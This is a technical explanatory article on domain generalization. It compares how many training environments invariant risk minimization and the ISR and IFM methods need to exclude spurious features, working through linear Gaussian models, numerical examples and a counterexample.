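# Domain generalization guarantees from few training environments

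## Environments, spurious features and what is being counted

Domain generalization is the area of machine learning concerned with models that must work on data from sources outside their training set. A company might train a diagnostic system on scans from four hospitals and then install it in forty. Each hospital has its own scanners, patients and practices, and some of these leave traces in the images that happen to correlate with the diagnosis. A model that relies on such traces does well at the four training hospitals but can do badly at a new one. Theorists have proved different answers for how many hospitals the company would need before training could rule these traces out, ranging from two to one more than the number of misleading features.

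The usual illustration is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical training set in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network can classify nearly all of these pictures correctly by checking whether the landscape is green or beige, but it then misses a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, had already shown this failure in a real system. A commercial image tagger found the cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but for a cow on a beach it listed water and seashore and no animal. They also measured the effect with wildlife cameras fixed at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from ten of the sites named the wrong species in 19% of new pictures from those sites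 and in 41% of pictures from nine other sites. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so the change of scenery is the more likely cause.

Much larger training sets had not removed the problem by 2025. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 real images in which a background or a prominent object points to the wrong answer, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. All 15 vision-language models tested scored below random guessing on these images, but between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores somewhat overstate the problem, because the images were drawn from ones that GPT-4o, one of the 15 models, had already got wrong. All 15 models are also now old.

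An agent trained by reward can go wrong in the same way. If its target is always beside a green door in training, it may learn to seek the door instead. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The number of different training settings needed to rule out such a proxy therefore matters to anyone who has to trust the agent in a new setting.

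### Why one source of data is not enough

Suppose all the photographs come from one country, where 80% of the cows stand on grass. There, the shape of the animal and the color of the ground both predict the label "cow", and nothing in the data shows which of the two belongs to the animal. More photographs from the same country only make the estimates of both correlations more precise. A second country, where 90% of cows stand on grass, helps because the correlation between grass and cows changes from one country to the other, while the correlation between shape and cows stays the same.

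Pooling the data discards that information. When two equal-sized collections are combined, the 80% and 90% become a single 85%, which looks like another dependable regularity. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common habit of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets has this effect.

Each country here is an *environment* (or domain), a source of data with its own probability distribution. An *invariant feature* has the same distribution, given the label, in every environment. A *spurious feature* has a relation to the label that changes between environments. The term "spurious" has stuck, but it is slightly misleading, because such a feature may be a real effect of the label that varies in strength, as a symptom may vary between hospitals. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids the term for this reason.

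Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the ordinary way to train. It picks the predictor f with the lowest average loss over all E training environments together:

minimize (1/E) Σ_e R_e(f),

where R_e(f) is the expected loss of f in environment e. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w on top of them. It minimizes the same average, but only over pairs that pass a test:

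minimize (1/E) Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w is a best possible classifier on Φ in every environment separately.

If Φ keeps the grass feature, the best weight on grass differs between the two countries, so no single w is optimal in both and the pair (Φ, w) fails that condition.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) works out a small case with two binary inputs, shape and color. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Color agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. ERM predicts from color, the better predictor in both. IRM predicts from shape, with a 25% error rate. In a new environment where color agrees 10% of the time, ERM's error rate rises to 90% and IRM's stays at 25%.

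The constraint is hard to optimize, so in practice people use a relaxed version that assumes a linear w and replaces the constraint with a penalty. Kamath and colleagues change the numbers slightly (shape agrees 90% of the time, color 80% and 75%) and find that the linear version yields a classifier that relies partly on color. Its squared-error loss under reversed colors is 0.38, against 0.28 for plain ERM and 0.18 for IRM with the original constraint. The linear assumption is less of a problem in the Gaussian model that most of the counting results use, because the best classifier on linear features of such data is linear.

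### The linear Gaussian model

Counting environments requires specifying how they differ. The standard choice is the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which each example in environment e arises in three steps.

1. The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
2. Two blocks of hidden features follow from the label. The invariant block z_c has d_c dimensions and a Gaussian distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every direction. The spurious block z_e has d_s dimensions, mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e².
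3. The learner observes only a mixture, x = A z_c + B z_e, where A and B are fixed matrices that lose no information.

The quantities η, μ_c, σ_c, A and B are the same in every environment. Only μ_e and σ_e depend on e, so each environment is specified by one vector of d_s numbers and one variance. In the photographs, μ_c would describe how cows differ from camels in shape, and μ_e would describe how their surroundings differ in country e.

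Without mixing, the problem would be almost trivial, because the learner could check each coordinate of x separately and drop those whose relation to y changes across environments. Mixing means that every coordinate can depend on both the animal and the background, as a pixel does, so the learner has to find the right directions in the whole space. The two blocks also have the same form, so in a single environment, swapping their roles explains the data equally well, as in the cow example.

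The goal is to learn the *optimal invariant predictor*, which recovers z_c from x, ignores z_e, and applies the best classifier for z_c alone, with weights 2μ_c/σ_c² and intercept log(η/(1−η)). This predictor has the smallest worst-case error when μ_e can take any value. It is usually not the most accurate predictor on the training data, because z_e carries information about y there.

The difference shows up if we give each training environment a twin with the same parameters, except that the spurious mean is −μ_e instead of μ_e. On the twins, a predictor loses whatever it gained from the spurious features, while the optimal invariant predictor performs exactly as before. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran a variant of this test on simulated data with d_c = 3 and d_s = 6, reversing the spurious means of new environments not used in training. They set the parameters so that invariant features alone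 gave 71.9% accuracy, while a predictor that could also use the spurious features could reach 99.8% on data like the training data. ERM did very well on unreversed data, but its accuracy fell sharply when the spurious means were reversed.

The reversed-mean test is deliberately harsh. Backgrounds in a new country may be less informative than in training without their correlation with the label reversing. In that case, giving up 28 points of accuracy is a large sacrifice to guard against a reversal that doesn't happen. The proofs concern the worst case, and whether that case is relevant depends on the application.

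### Environment complexity

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *environment complexity* for the number E of training environments that a method needs to recover an invariant predictor. The definition assumes unlimited data from every environment. This is unrealistic, but it separates a shortage of data within each environment from a shortage of environments, which are easy to confuse. If each environment is a hospital, having too few scans per hospital makes the averages noisy, and more scans from the same hospitals will help. When there are too few hospitals, even exact averages can be consistent with two incompatible accounts of which features are stable. Unlimited data remove the noise, so any remaining ambiguity comes from the number and variety of environments.

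The drawback of counting environments is that the count does not measure the amount of data. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a required number of samples per environment that falls as environments are added, but never below a fixed minimum. The count is also informative only if the environments differ in useful ways. Two random halves of one dataset are formally two environments, but splitting the dataset adds no information. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that diversity matters more than number, and that a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

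### The baseline: more than d_s environments for linear IRM

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that IRM needs more than d_s environments under this model when the representation and classifier are linear. This requirement comes from comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns.

A single feature can be built from the spurious block alone as p·z_e, where p is a unit vector with d_s entries. In environment e, this feature has mean y·(p·μ_e) and variance σ_e², so its best weight is 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e². The feature passes IRM's test if this weight is the same in every environment, which means p·μ_e = c·σ_e² for some fixed c and every e. Each environment adds one linear equation in the d_s unknowns of p, so a solution exists if there are d_s environments or fewer and their spurious means are linearly independent.

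For example, let d_s = 2 and σ_e = 1, with μ_1 = (2, 0) and μ_2 = (0, 1). Although the spurious features have very different means in the two environments, the combination "first feature plus twice the second" has mean 2y and variance 5 in both. Its best weight is therefore 2·2/5 = 0.8 in both, and no amount of data from these two environments will reveal that it is spurious. In a third environment with μ_3 = (1, 1), the combination has mean 3y and its best weight is 1.2, which shows that it is not invariant. No other combination of the two spurious features has the same best weight in all three environments either.

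When environments are few, IRM selects a predictor that uses spurious features over the optimal invariant predictor. IRM minimizes training loss among the representations that satisfy its invariance constraint. A spurious feature that satisfies the constraint adds information about the label, so a predictor that includes it has strictly lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor. With d_s spurious dimensions and E environments, d_s + 1 − E spurious dimensions can satisfy the constraint. For six spurious dimensions and three environments, that is four.

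In the other direction, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with more than d_s environments, any linear representation that passes IRM's test and has a nonzero best classifier contains no spurious features. The result requires two conditions to rule out coincidences. No spurious mean may be a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights, and a certain ratio of variances to means must differ between at least two environments. With exactly d_s + 1 environments, a linear relation among the means forces this ratio to be equal in all environments, so the proof only covers d_s + 2 or more. Later papers quote d_s + 1 for IRM. "More than d_s" is the safer wording, though the difference of one hardly matters when d_s is in the thousands.

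The simulation fits the theory well. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM on the reversed data, though it occasionally succeeded with six. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. Training often fell back to the ERM solution unless the penalty and learning rate were tuned carefully. The theorem is about the best solution of the IRM problem and doesn't guarantee that an optimizer will find it.

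An older count by Arjovsky and colleagues was even higher. For data in d dimensions and a representation of rank r (one that keeps r independent directions), it requires about d − r + d/r environments, or nine in the simulated case. They called this result pessimistic and noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They wrote that explaining when so few can suffice was a promising line of work.

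Two later methods address it with different statistics of the same data. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) introduces invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), which looks for directions in which the class averages or class covariances do not change across environments, then trains an ordinary classifier on those directions alone. Iterative feature matching (IFM), from Chen and colleagues, shrinks the feature space in rounds, each time keeping only what matches across a fresh group of environments.

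| Method | Environments needed | What it uses from each environment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear IRM | more than d_s | the best classifier on the chosen features | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | the average of x within one class | Wang and colleagues |
| IFM | of the order of log d_s | the covariance of x within a class, matched in rounds | Chen and colleagues |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | the covariance of x within one class, compared between two environments | Wang and colleagues |

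For 1,000 spurious dimensions, the guarantees require 1,001 environments for ISR-Mean, 7 times an unspecified constant for IFM, and 2 for ISR-Cov. A mean supplies one vector per environment, whereas a covariance matrix describes the spread in every direction, which helps explain why IFM and ISR-Cov need fewer environments. Both require that spread to change between environments, but ISR-Mean does not. ISR-Cov needs only two environments with different spurious variances, a weaker condition than the one on variances in the IRM proof. In the model, a change in σ_e alters the spread in all d_s spurious directions together. IFM allows more general covariances, but each one must contain independent random variation.

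## Recovering invariant features from class averages

ISR-Mean uses only the average of the examples in one class from each environment. In the cow example, it averages the cow photographs from each country separately. Cows have the same shape everywhere, so shape contributes equally to every average, and any difference between two countries' averages must come from the backgrounds. Wang and colleagues turn this observation into a four-step procedure.

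1. In each environment e, compute the average x̄_e of all examples with the label +1.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the E averages. PCA returns perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue, a number that measures how much the averages vary along that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that they do not vary at all.
3. Discard the directions with positive eigenvalues.
4. Project the training data from all environments and both classes onto the remaining directions, and fit an ordinary linear classifier by ERM.

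Step 1 has to use one class at a time because the two classes have opposite means in the linear Gaussian model. If the classes are equally common, the average over all examples is zero in every environment, so it can't help identify the invariant features.

Stationary subspace analysis, an earlier method from signal processing, uses a similar idea. It divides a multichannel recording into periods and looks for the part of the signal that stays the same throughout. It can help separate task-related brain activity from activity that changes as the person tires. In *Fano schemes of generic intersections and machine learning*, Király and Larsen (2013) asked how many periods the method needs to identify the stationary part, a question close to that of environment complexity.

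### Why d_s + 1 environments are enough

In the linear model, the class average in environment e is

x̄_e = Aμ_c + Bμ_e.

Subtracting the average of environment 1 removes the invariant term:

x̄_e − x̄_1 = B(μ_e − μ_1).

Every difference between averages is therefore a linear combination of the d_s columns of B, which are the directions in which spurious features affect the data. The proof works only if these differences span all d_s directions.

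A set of points is *affinely independent* if none of them lies in the flat space through the others. For instance, three such points cannot lie on one line, and four cannot lie in one plane. The means μ_1, …, μ_E are affinely independent exactly when the differences μ_2 − μ_1, …, μ_E − μ_1 are linearly independent. With d_s + 1 affinely independent means, there are d_s linearly independent differences, which span the d_s-dimensional space. B loses no information, so the differences between the class averages span all the columns of B.

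The directions that survive step 3 are those perpendicular to every column of B. For any such direction p,

p·x = p·(A z_c) + p·(B z_e) = p·(A z_c),

so the feature p·x contains nothing spurious.

Step 3 also preserves all of z_c. The observed data have d_c + d_s dimensions, so d_c directions remain after the projection. If one of them gave zero for every value of z_c, it would be perpendicular to the columns of both A and B. Only the zero vector is, because the full mixing is invertible. The projected data are therefore z_c up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, and the best linear classifier on them is the optimal invariant predictor.

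For example, this can recover the invariant feature z_c when both observed coordinates mix it with the spurious feature z_e. Suppose x_1 = z_c + z_e and x_2 = z_c − z_e. The class averages then differ across environments along the direction (1, −1). The perpendicular direction (1, 1) gives x_1 + x_2 = 2z_c, because the z_e terms cancel.

The number of environments required also follows from the proof, because the first environment serves as a reference point and each further one can remove at most one direction. Finding the subspace does not depend on the variances or on the data being Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption matters only for the claim that a linear classifier is optimal.

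A space of d_s dimensions holds at most d_s + 1 affinely independent points, so when E is larger than d_s + 1, the condition on the means can only require that some d_s + 1 of them be affinely independent. The similar condition in the IRM theorem has to be read in a similar way. Means drawn independently from a continuous distribution satisfy the condition with probability one. If d_s is 2 or more, means that all lie on a line do not satisfy it, however many there are.

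### An example with two spurious features

Take one invariant feature and two spurious ones, with no mixing, so that x = (z_c, z_e). Three environments have these averages for the positive class:

- environment 1: (1, 2, 0)
- environment 2: (1, 0, 2)
- environment 3: (1, −1, −1)

The first coordinate is 1 in every environment. The differences from environment 1 are (0, −2, 2) and (0, −3, −1), which are linearly independent, so they span the plane of the second and third coordinates. PCA gives eigenvalues of 16/9 for the direction (0, 1, 1), 4/3 for (0, 1, −1) and 0 for (1, 0, 0). ISR-Mean keeps only (1, 0, 0), which is the invariant feature.

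With only the first two environments, there is one difference, (0, −2, 2). The direction (0, 1, 1) is perpendicular to it, so its eigenvalue is now zero. This direction corresponds to the sum of the two spurious features, and that sum averages 2 in both environments.

If every feature has variance 1 and the classes are equally common, the sum of the spurious features has mean 2y and variance 2, so its best weight is 2·2/2 = 2. The invariant feature has the same best weight, so the fitted classifier predicts the sign of x_1 + x_2 + x_3.

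| Predictor | Environments 1 and 2 | Environment 3 | Environments 1 and 2 with spurious means reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x_1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Sign of x_1 + x_2 + x_3 | 96% | 28% | 28% |

The flawed predictor is 12 points more accurate on data from the two training environments. When the spurious means change sign, the total x_1 + x_2 + x_3 has mean −y instead of 3y, and the predictor is wrong more than half the time. The same happens in environment 3 without any artificial reversal. Testing on held-out data from environments 1 and 2 would not have revealed this failure.

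No other method could have done better with these two environments. Given the label, the sum of the spurious features has exactly the same distribution in both, so it meets the definition of an invariant feature in the available data. If the variance of the spurious features had differed between the environments, ISR-Cov could have used that difference.

When there are too few environments, the 2022 version of the algorithm keeps the d_c directions with the lowest eigenvalues. In the example, that would mean choosing one direction from a plane with eigenvalue zero, which could discard the invariant feature. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) recommend discarding only the directions that visibly vary. This protects the invariant features but leaves d_s + 1 − E spurious dimensions in the data.

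A user may not be able to tell from the eigenvalues that environments are missing. With E environments in general position, E − 1 eigenvalues are positive whether E equals d_s + 1 or is smaller. The user would need d_s + 2 environments to see the number of positive eigenvalues stop growing, so the guarantee at exactly d_s + 1 is most useful to someone who already knows d_s.

### Comparison with IRM

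ISR-Mean and IRM need about the same number of environments. When there are too few environments and the spurious variances are equal across them, both methods also fail to exclude the same spurious directions. For a purely spurious feature p·z_e, IRM requires p·μ_e to be proportional to σ_e², while ISR-Mean requires p·μ_e to be constant across environments. These conditions are the same when the variances are equal.

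Wang and colleagues describe the environment complexity of the two methods as identical, but ISR-Mean has a small advantage at exactly d_s + 1 environments. Suppose one invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in both environments, and one spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The class averages are (1, 1) and (1, 2), so ISR-Mean correctly discards the second coordinate. IRM can use the combination z_c + 0.414 z_e, which passes its test because the best weight on it is 2.41 in both environments. This combination is 90% and 93% accurate in the two environments, compared with 84% for the invariant feature alone, so IRM selects a predictor that relies on the spurious feature. If the spurious means change sign, the combination's accuracy falls to 71% and 56%.

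This doesn't contradict the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which assumes a condition on the variances that excludes this case. ISR-Mean doesn't need that condition. The simulation by Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that IRM doesn't always fail with d_s + 1 training environments.

The larger practical difference is in optimization, where IRM can fail to find a solution even with enough environments. ISR-Mean computes averages, finds eigenvectors and fits a logistic regression. Standard algorithms solve the eigenvector problem exactly, and logistic regression has a convex loss, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

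The relaxed form of IRM can also fail for a reason unrelated to the search. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments from the family in their shape-and-color example determine which predictors are invariant. The linear version of IRM still relies partly on color there because it tests for a weaker kind of invariance, so more environments of the same type would not necessarily help.

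ISR-Mean is simpler than IRM but relies more heavily on the linear model. IRM can be applied to a neural network end to end, whereas ISR-Mean needs features in which the spurious part already occupies a linear subspace.

### More classes, fewer environments

ISR-Mean uses only one class. In the binary model this loses no information about the spurious directions, because the negative class has mean −(Aμ_c + Bμ_e), so its differences between environments are those of the positive class with the sign changed. With several classes whose means can vary separately, each class could reveal different spurious directions.

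Balasubramaniam, Wang and Zhao (2022), in *Invariant Feature Subspace Recovery for Multi-Class Classification*, use this in an algorithm called ISR-Multiclass. It runs PCA on the environment averages of each class separately and keeps the E − 1 directions in which they vary. It then pools the directions from all k classes, finds the d_s-dimensional space that they span, and fits a classifier on what is perpendicular to that space. The classes supply k(E − 1) directions in total. These can cover the spurious space only if k(E − 1) ≥ d_s, which gives the stated requirement of

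E ≥ ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 spurious dimensions, ten classes would reduce the number of environments from 1,001 to 101, and 1,000 classes would reduce it to two.

The theorem needs a stronger assumption than the one Wang and colleagues make in their 2023 paper. They assume that the spurious means μ_{y,e}, taken over all classes y and environments e, span as many dimensions as possible. Their proof shows that k(E − 1) ≥ d_s is necessary, then uses this assumption to conclude that the pooled directions span the spurious space. But those directions come from differences between environments within a class, which can fail to span the space even when the means do.

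Here is a counterexample with two classes, two spurious features and two environments, which is the number that the formula requires.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Class 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The four means span the plane, so the assumption holds. But both differences are (1, 0), so the algorithm does not identify the second feature as spurious. That feature has mean 0 in class 1 and mean 1 in class 2 in both environments, so it looks like an excellent invariant feature, although a third environment could reverse it. The algorithm also needs two spurious directions but finds only one, so it picks the other arbitrarily and may discard something useful.

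We can fix this by assuming that the k(E − 1) differences μ_{y,e} − μ_{y,1} themselves span the spurious space, and the proof then works as it does for ISR-Mean. This assumption holds with probability one if the means of all classes vary independently at random. The paper's simulations draw the means this way, so they would not have exposed the gap.

Real environments may shift every class by the same amount, as happens in the counterexample between environments 1 and 2. For example, a new scanner might brighten every image regardless of diagnosis. If all shifts are of this type, extra classes add no information and the requirement returns to d_s + 1. The reduction from having k classes therefore depends on environments affecting the classes differently, and k alone is a poor guide to its size.

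### Regression

When the target is a number instead of a class, there is no class to average over. ISR-Regression, also from the 2023 paper, averages all the data in each environment and otherwise proceeds like ISR-Mean. To make this work, Wang and colleagues change the causal graph, the account of which variables produce which others. In the classification model, the label produces both kinds of features. In the regression model, the invariant features come first and produce everything else:

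- z_c has the same Gaussian distribution in every environment, with mean μ_c;
- y = w·z_c + b, with the same w and b everywhere;
- z_e = W_e z_c + b_e, where the matrix W_e and the vector b_e depend on the environment.

For house prices, z_c could be a house's size and condition, y its price, and z_e the style of the estate agency's photographs. The spurious features have mean μ_e = W_e μ_c + b_e, so the average of all data in environment e is again Aμ_c + Bμ_e. The earlier proof still applies, and d_s + 1 environments with affinely independent μ_e are enough.

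The drawback of ISR-Regression is that z_c must have the same average in every environment. If one agency sells larger houses than another, the average size differs between environments, and ISR-Regression will discard size as spurious. ISR-Mean is less prone to this problem because averaging within a class removes the effect of differences in class frequency.

There is also reason to doubt that the regression theorem improves on ordinary training. In this model, y depends on z_c alone, and x determines z_c exactly, so least squares on the pooled data can reach zero error without using z_e. Another predictor could match it only if some combination of the spurious features were the same linear function of z_c in every environment. That combination would then have the same average in every environment, which affine independence rules out. So whenever the theorem applies, ERM with unlimited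 data finds the same predictor. Two environments are often enough for ERM to do this, because the paper assumes d_s ≤ d_c, and no combination of the spurious features will be the same function of z_c under two unrelated matrices W_1 and W_2.

Regression differs from classification because of its causal graph. In classification, the spurious features add information about the label, but in the regression graph they add nothing once z_c is available. ERM does have larger errors than ISR-Regression in the paper's simulation, but the spurious features there have 50 times the scale of the invariant ones. The paper uses this setting because it makes invariant features harder to learn under regularization (a penalty on large weights).

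## Recovering invariant features from two covariance matrices

ISR-Mean exposes at most one new spurious direction with each extra environment, but the difference between two covariance matrices can expose all the spurious directions at once. The diagonal entries of a covariance matrix are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together.

Suppose cows vary equally in shape in two countries, but one country is all pasture while the other also has snow and beaches. The backgrounds of cow photographs then vary more in the second country. We can detect this difference by comparing how much the photographs vary in each country, even if the average background is the same.

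### Why the invariant part cancels

Let Σ_c be the covariance of the invariant features within one class and Σ_e that of the spurious features in environment e. If the two blocks are uncorrelated given the label, the observed data in that class have covariance

AΣ_cAᵀ + BΣ_eBᵀ.

The first term is the same in every environment, so subtracting the covariance of a second environment e' leaves

D = B(Σ_e − Σ_e')Bᵀ.

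The method keeps the directions in the null space of D, which are the vectors p with Dp = 0. Because B loses no information, Dp = 0 implies (Σ_e − Σ_e')Bᵀp = 0. If Σ_e − Σ_e' is invertible, Bᵀp = 0, so the feature p·x does not depend on z_e. As with ISR-Mean, d_c such directions remain, and together they preserve all of z_c.

The calculation has to use one class at a time. If the classes are pooled, the label makes the two blocks covary by an amount that depends on μ_e, so the cross terms differ between environments and don't cancel.

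### Two versions of the algorithm

ISR-Cov, from Wang and colleagues, puts this into four steps.

1. Compute the covariance of the positive class in each environment, pick two environments where it differs, and subtract.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the difference.
3. Keep the d_c eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are closest to zero, ignoring sign.
4. Project the data and fit a classifier as in ISR-Mean.

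Their theorem assumes the linear Gaussian model, where Σ_e = σ_e²I and the difference is (σ_e² − σ_e'²)BBᵀ. If σ_e ≠ σ_e' for some pair of environments, then with unlimited data the difference has exactly d_c zero eigenvalues and the classifier is the optimal invariant predictor, regardless of the number of spurious dimensions.

The theorem also places no condition on the spurious means, which could be identical in the two environments. ISR-Cov treats a feature as unreliable if its variance changes between environments. This is safe in the model because every feature whose mean can change also changes in variance. Real features may not satisfy this assumption, and relying on it is the main drawback of reducing the required number of environments from d_s + 1 to two.

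Chen and colleagues give nearly the same algorithm in an appendix to their paper on IFM. It also subtracts the two covariances and removes the d_s directions identified by their difference, but it then computes the classifier from a formula instead of training one. The weights are Σ'†μ', where μ' and Σ' are the mean and covariance of the positive class after the projection, and † denotes a pseudo-inverse (an inverse that ignores the removed directions). Chen and colleagues prove that this classifier equals the optimal invariant predictor.

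Their model allows more general covariances. Σ_c can be any fixed invertible matrix, and Σ_e is an arbitrary matrix plus GGᵀ, where G is a square matrix of independent standard normal entries drawn separately for each environment. The random part makes Σ_e − Σ_e' invertible with probability one. Wang and colleagues call the appendix algorithm concurrent work under stricter assumptions. The two sets of assumptions are hard to rank, because one requires equal spurious variance in every direction and the other rules that out with probability one. The derivation above covers both sets.

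Chen and colleagues call their own algorithm "extremely brittle" and say that it relies on specifics of the data model, such as Gaussianity, and can't be extended to other settings. But only the final classifier relies on Gaussianity, since the subtraction works for any distribution with finite covariances. Wang and colleagues also extended the method to another setting by running ISR-Cov on features from trained neural networks. The criticism of brittleness applies more strongly to the conditions on the covariances.

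### A worked example

The two environments that defeated ISR-Mean had class averages (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), with the invariant feature first. The sum of the two spurious features averaged 2 in both, so it looked invariant. Now let every feature have variance 1 in environment 1, and let both spurious features have variance 4 in environment 2. The spurious covariances are diag(1, 1) and diag(4, 4), and the difference between the full matrices is

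diag(1, 1, 1) − diag(1, 4, 4) = diag(0, −3, −3).

The only direction with eigenvalue zero is (1, 0, 0). The sum of the spurious features no longer passes as invariant, because its variance is 2 in environment 1 and 8 in environment 2. The fitted classifier outputs the sign of x_1 as its label and is 84% accurate in every environment, including those where the spurious means reverse.

If only the first spurious feature changes its variance, the spurious covariances are diag(1, 1) and diag(4, 1), and the difference between the full covariances is diag(0, −3, 0). Two eigenvalues are now zero. ISR-Cov is set to keep one direction, but the eigenvalues don't determine which direction in the plane of x_1 and x_3 that should be. If it keeps x_3, the classifier is 50% accurate in environment 1 and 98% accurate in environment 2, and its accuracy falls to 2% if the means of environment 2 reverse.

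The training data did show that x_3 was unstable, since its class average moved from 0 to 2. The averages reveal the direction (0, 1, −1) and the covariances reveal (0, 1, 0), which together span the spurious plane. A method that used both would have succeeded here with two environments, but ISR-Mean uses only the averages and ISR-Cov uses only the covariances.

### Spurious directions that the difference misses

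With two spurious features, whether the subtraction works depends on the whole matrix Σ_e − Σ_e':

| Spurious features in environment 1 | Spurious features in environment 2 | Eigenvalues of Σ_e − Σ_e' | Spurious direction that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| variances 1 and 1, uncorrelated | variances 4 and 4, uncorrelated | −3, −3 | none |
| variances 1 and 1, uncorrelated | variances 4 and 1, uncorrelated | −3, 0 | the second feature |
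| variances 1 and 1, uncorrelated | variances 2.5 and 2.5, covariance 1.5 | −3, 0 | the first minus the second |
| variances 1 and 4, uncorrelated | variances 4 and 1, uncorrelated | −3, 3 | none |

In the third row, the variance of both features changes, so checking each feature separately would reveal no problem. But their difference has variance 2 in both environments, so the algorithm keeps it. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about shifts in means, which can be large when measured coordinate by coordinate yet leave some directions almost unchanged. They recommend checking the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that combines the shifts.

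The last row shows that the usual informal condition, that the variance must change along every spurious direction, is slightly too strong. The sum of the two features has variance 5 in both environments, but the algorithm still rejects it because the covariance between the sum and the difference changes from −3 to 3. The proof only requires Σ_e − Σ_e' to be invertible.

A method that looks only for features whose own variances match would accept that sum. Feature matching, which IFM uses, therefore needs more than two environments even in a model where subtraction needs only two. The last row also shows why ISR-Cov ignores the signs of the eigenvalues. If it kept the feature with the lowest eigenvalue instead of the one with the eigenvalue closest to zero, it would keep a spurious feature with eigenvalue −3.

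If the spurious covariance doesn't change between environments, the difference is zero and the method rules out no directions. This can easily happen in practice. One of the standard synthetic tests for invariant learning has equal spurious variances in all environments, so Wang and colleagues had to alter it before using it to check the theorem for ISR-Cov.

### Invariant features that change their spread

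The derivation also needs Σ_c to be exactly the same in both environments. Suppose the second country has more breeds of cattle, so that cows there vary more in shape around the same average. The invariant term would then no longer cancel in the subtraction, though ISR-Mean would be unaffected.

Suppose the variance of the invariant feature rises from 1 to 3 between the two environments, while the variances of two spurious features rise from 1 to 2. Subtracting the second covariance matrix from the first gives diag(−2, −1, −1). No eigenvalue is zero, and the ones closest to zero correspond to the spurious features, so ISR-Cov keeps a spurious direction and discards the invariant feature.

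Smaller changes cause less error, but when the features are mixed, these changes can still let z_e leak into the recovered feature. For example, if x_1 = z_c + z_e and x_2 = z_e, the correct feature is x_1 − x_2 = z_c.

- If the invariant variance rises from 1 to 1.3 and the spurious variance from 1 to 4, ISR-Cov returns z_c − 0.05z_e, up to scale.
- If both variances rise from 1 to 1.3, it returns z_c − 0.62z_e.

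The method can be useful when the invariant spread changes, but only if that change is small compared with the change in the spurious spread. The exact guarantee requires the invariant spread to be constant.

### Blocks that vary together within a class

Hospitals often scan very sick patients in bed with a portable machine. Among patients with the same diagnosis, disease severity, taken here as an invariant feature, would then be correlated with the marks the machine leaves on the image. If z_c and z_e have covariance C_e within the class, the covariance of the observed data gains the terms AC_eBᵀ + BC_eᵀAᵀ. These cancel in the subtraction if C_e is the same in both hospitals. The theorems make the stronger assumption that C_e is zero.

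The trouble comes when one hospital follows the practice and the other doesn't. Take one invariant and one spurious feature, without mixing, each with class mean 1. In environment 1 both have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated. In environment 2 the spurious variance is 4 and the covariance between the features is 1. Subtracting the first matrix from the second gives zero for the invariant variance, 3 for the spurious variance and 1 for the covariance. The eigenvalues are 3.30 and −0.30, and the direction that ISR-Cov keeps is

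z_c − 0.30z_e.

A classifier on this feature is 75% and 79% accurate in the two training environments, below the 84% that z_c alone gives. In a new environment like the first but with a spurious mean of 4, its accuracy falls to 42%.

With exact data, the absence of a zero eigenvalue would show that some assumption had failed, both here and in the cattle breed example, but a user with real data would probably attribute its absence to noise.

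Zhou and colleagues list a similar condition among those that allow efficient recovery. It requires invariant and spurious features to be uncorrelated within each environment when the classes are pooled. This generally fails in the Gaussian classification model because both sets of features depend on the label.

### Noise, and averaging over pairs of environments

With finite data, none of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, so the algorithm must distinguish small real differences from sampling error. For a Gaussian feature with variance 1, a variance estimate from 10,000 examples is typically off by about 0.014, and the difference between two such estimates by about 0.02. A rise in spurious variance from 1 to 4 is therefore easy to detect, but a rise from 1 to 1.02 is no larger than the typical sampling error. Wang and colleagues warn that ISR-Cov becomes unreliable when σ_e and σ_e' are close.

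When more than two environments are available, a more robust version of the algorithm runs the subtraction on many pairs of environments, up to all E(E − 1)/2 of them. Each pair yields an estimate of the d_c-dimensional invariant subspace. The algorithm then computes the *flag mean* of these estimates, a kind of average for subspaces. One way to compute it is to represent each subspace by its projection matrix, average these matrices, and keep the d_c eigenvectors of the average with the largest eigenvalues. For example, if three pairs give directions in a plane that are off by 10, −4 and −3 degrees, the flag mean is off by about 1 degree.

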